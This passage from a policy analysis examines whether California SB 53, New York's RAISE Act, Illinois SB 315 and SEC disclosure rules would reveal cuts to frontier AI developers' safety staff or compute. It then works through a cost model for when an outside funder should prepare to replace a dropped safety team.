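SB 53 also requires a report when a developer releases a new frontier model. In it, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It doesn't have to state how long the tests lasted. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. Those summaries are exempt from the state's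 public records law, so the public can't use them as a warning.

None of these duties covers safety compute, headcount or days of testing. A developer could add them voluntarily, and Dean and Larsen suggest putting compute disclosures in the SB 53 framework as a first step. Such a promise would then be harder to ignore, because the law requires large developers to comply with their frameworks and forbids materially false statements about compliance. These requirements also give cautious lawyers a reason to keep numbers out of the framework.

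New York's RAISE Act seems to have the same gap. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists transparency reports, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reports as obligations common to the New York law, the California law and parts of the EU's AI Act. A developer could meet all of these after shrinking its safety team, if the remaining staff still did the required assessments.

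Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which is closely modelled on the California and New York laws. Large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The bill also sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). An auditor could notice that a company no longer has enough staff to do what its framework promises. But if the framework gives no figure for staff or compute, the auditor has no fixed standard to compare them with.

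The law takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit duties don't begin until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Even then, an annual audit may not report a cut until many months after it happened.

Securities rules produce better financial figures, but they do not require companies to report safety spending separately. Accounting standards require companies to report total research and development expenses. Under a rule adopted in 2020, the US Securities and Exchange Commission asks companies to describe their workforce, including the number of employees, where this is material. The rule also covers any workforce measures that managers focus on in running the business, so it could apply to safety headcount if a company's managers used that figure. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic's draft prospectus did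 not disclose its spending on safety research.

Listed companies must also report the departure of certain top executives, such as the chief executive or finance chief, within four business days. The rule usually doesn't cover a head of safety, so Anthropic could lose its most senior safety researcher without having to tell investors, unless the loss mattered enough to require disclosure for another reason.

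### How much warning a funder needs

An outside funder, such as a foundation, could pay an independent group to continue research that a developer drops. Suppose the funder needs nine months to find a leader, recruit researchers and arrange compute. If the funder had started when Leike resigned in May 2024, a replacement for Superalignment would have been ready in February 2025. If it had started at the board crisis in November 2023, the replacement would have been ready in August 2024, and the work would have stopped for three months instead of nine.

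Anyone who acts on early signs will sometimes prepare for cuts that never happen. The salaries in Anthropic's job advertisements give a rough idea of the cost. At $275,000 a year each, a team of seven, the size of Mission Alignment, would cost about $160,000 a month before compute and overheads. Leading alignment researchers would probably cost more.

Suppose the funder would waste $400,000 on preparations if no cut followed, and that each month of continued research is worth $160,000 more than it costs. A sign that arrives six months earlier saves $960,000 of value if the cut happens. If q is the chance that it happens, preparing is worthwhile when

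960,000q > 400,000(1 − q),

which is true when q is above about 29%. With only one month of extra warning, q must be above about 71%. The funder can therefore do better with an early sign that is wrong two times out of three than with a late one that is wrong one time out of three.

The estimated yearly risk of 18% is below the 29% threshold, so this funder should not prepare to replace a safety team chosen at random. A warning sign that doubled the estimate to 36% would justify preparing. The threshold would be lower if the new group could do useful research even when the developer kept its own team. That seems likely, since few people think there is already too much research on controlling advanced AI.

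Outside funding cannot replace all the safety work that a developer cuts. An outside group can study how to control future models, as Superalignment did, but it can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides access, and it cannot delay a launch. Funders could shorten the nine months by expanding an existing organisation. METR already has staff, money and access to Anthropic's systems, so it could probably take on more testers much sooner than a new group could start work.
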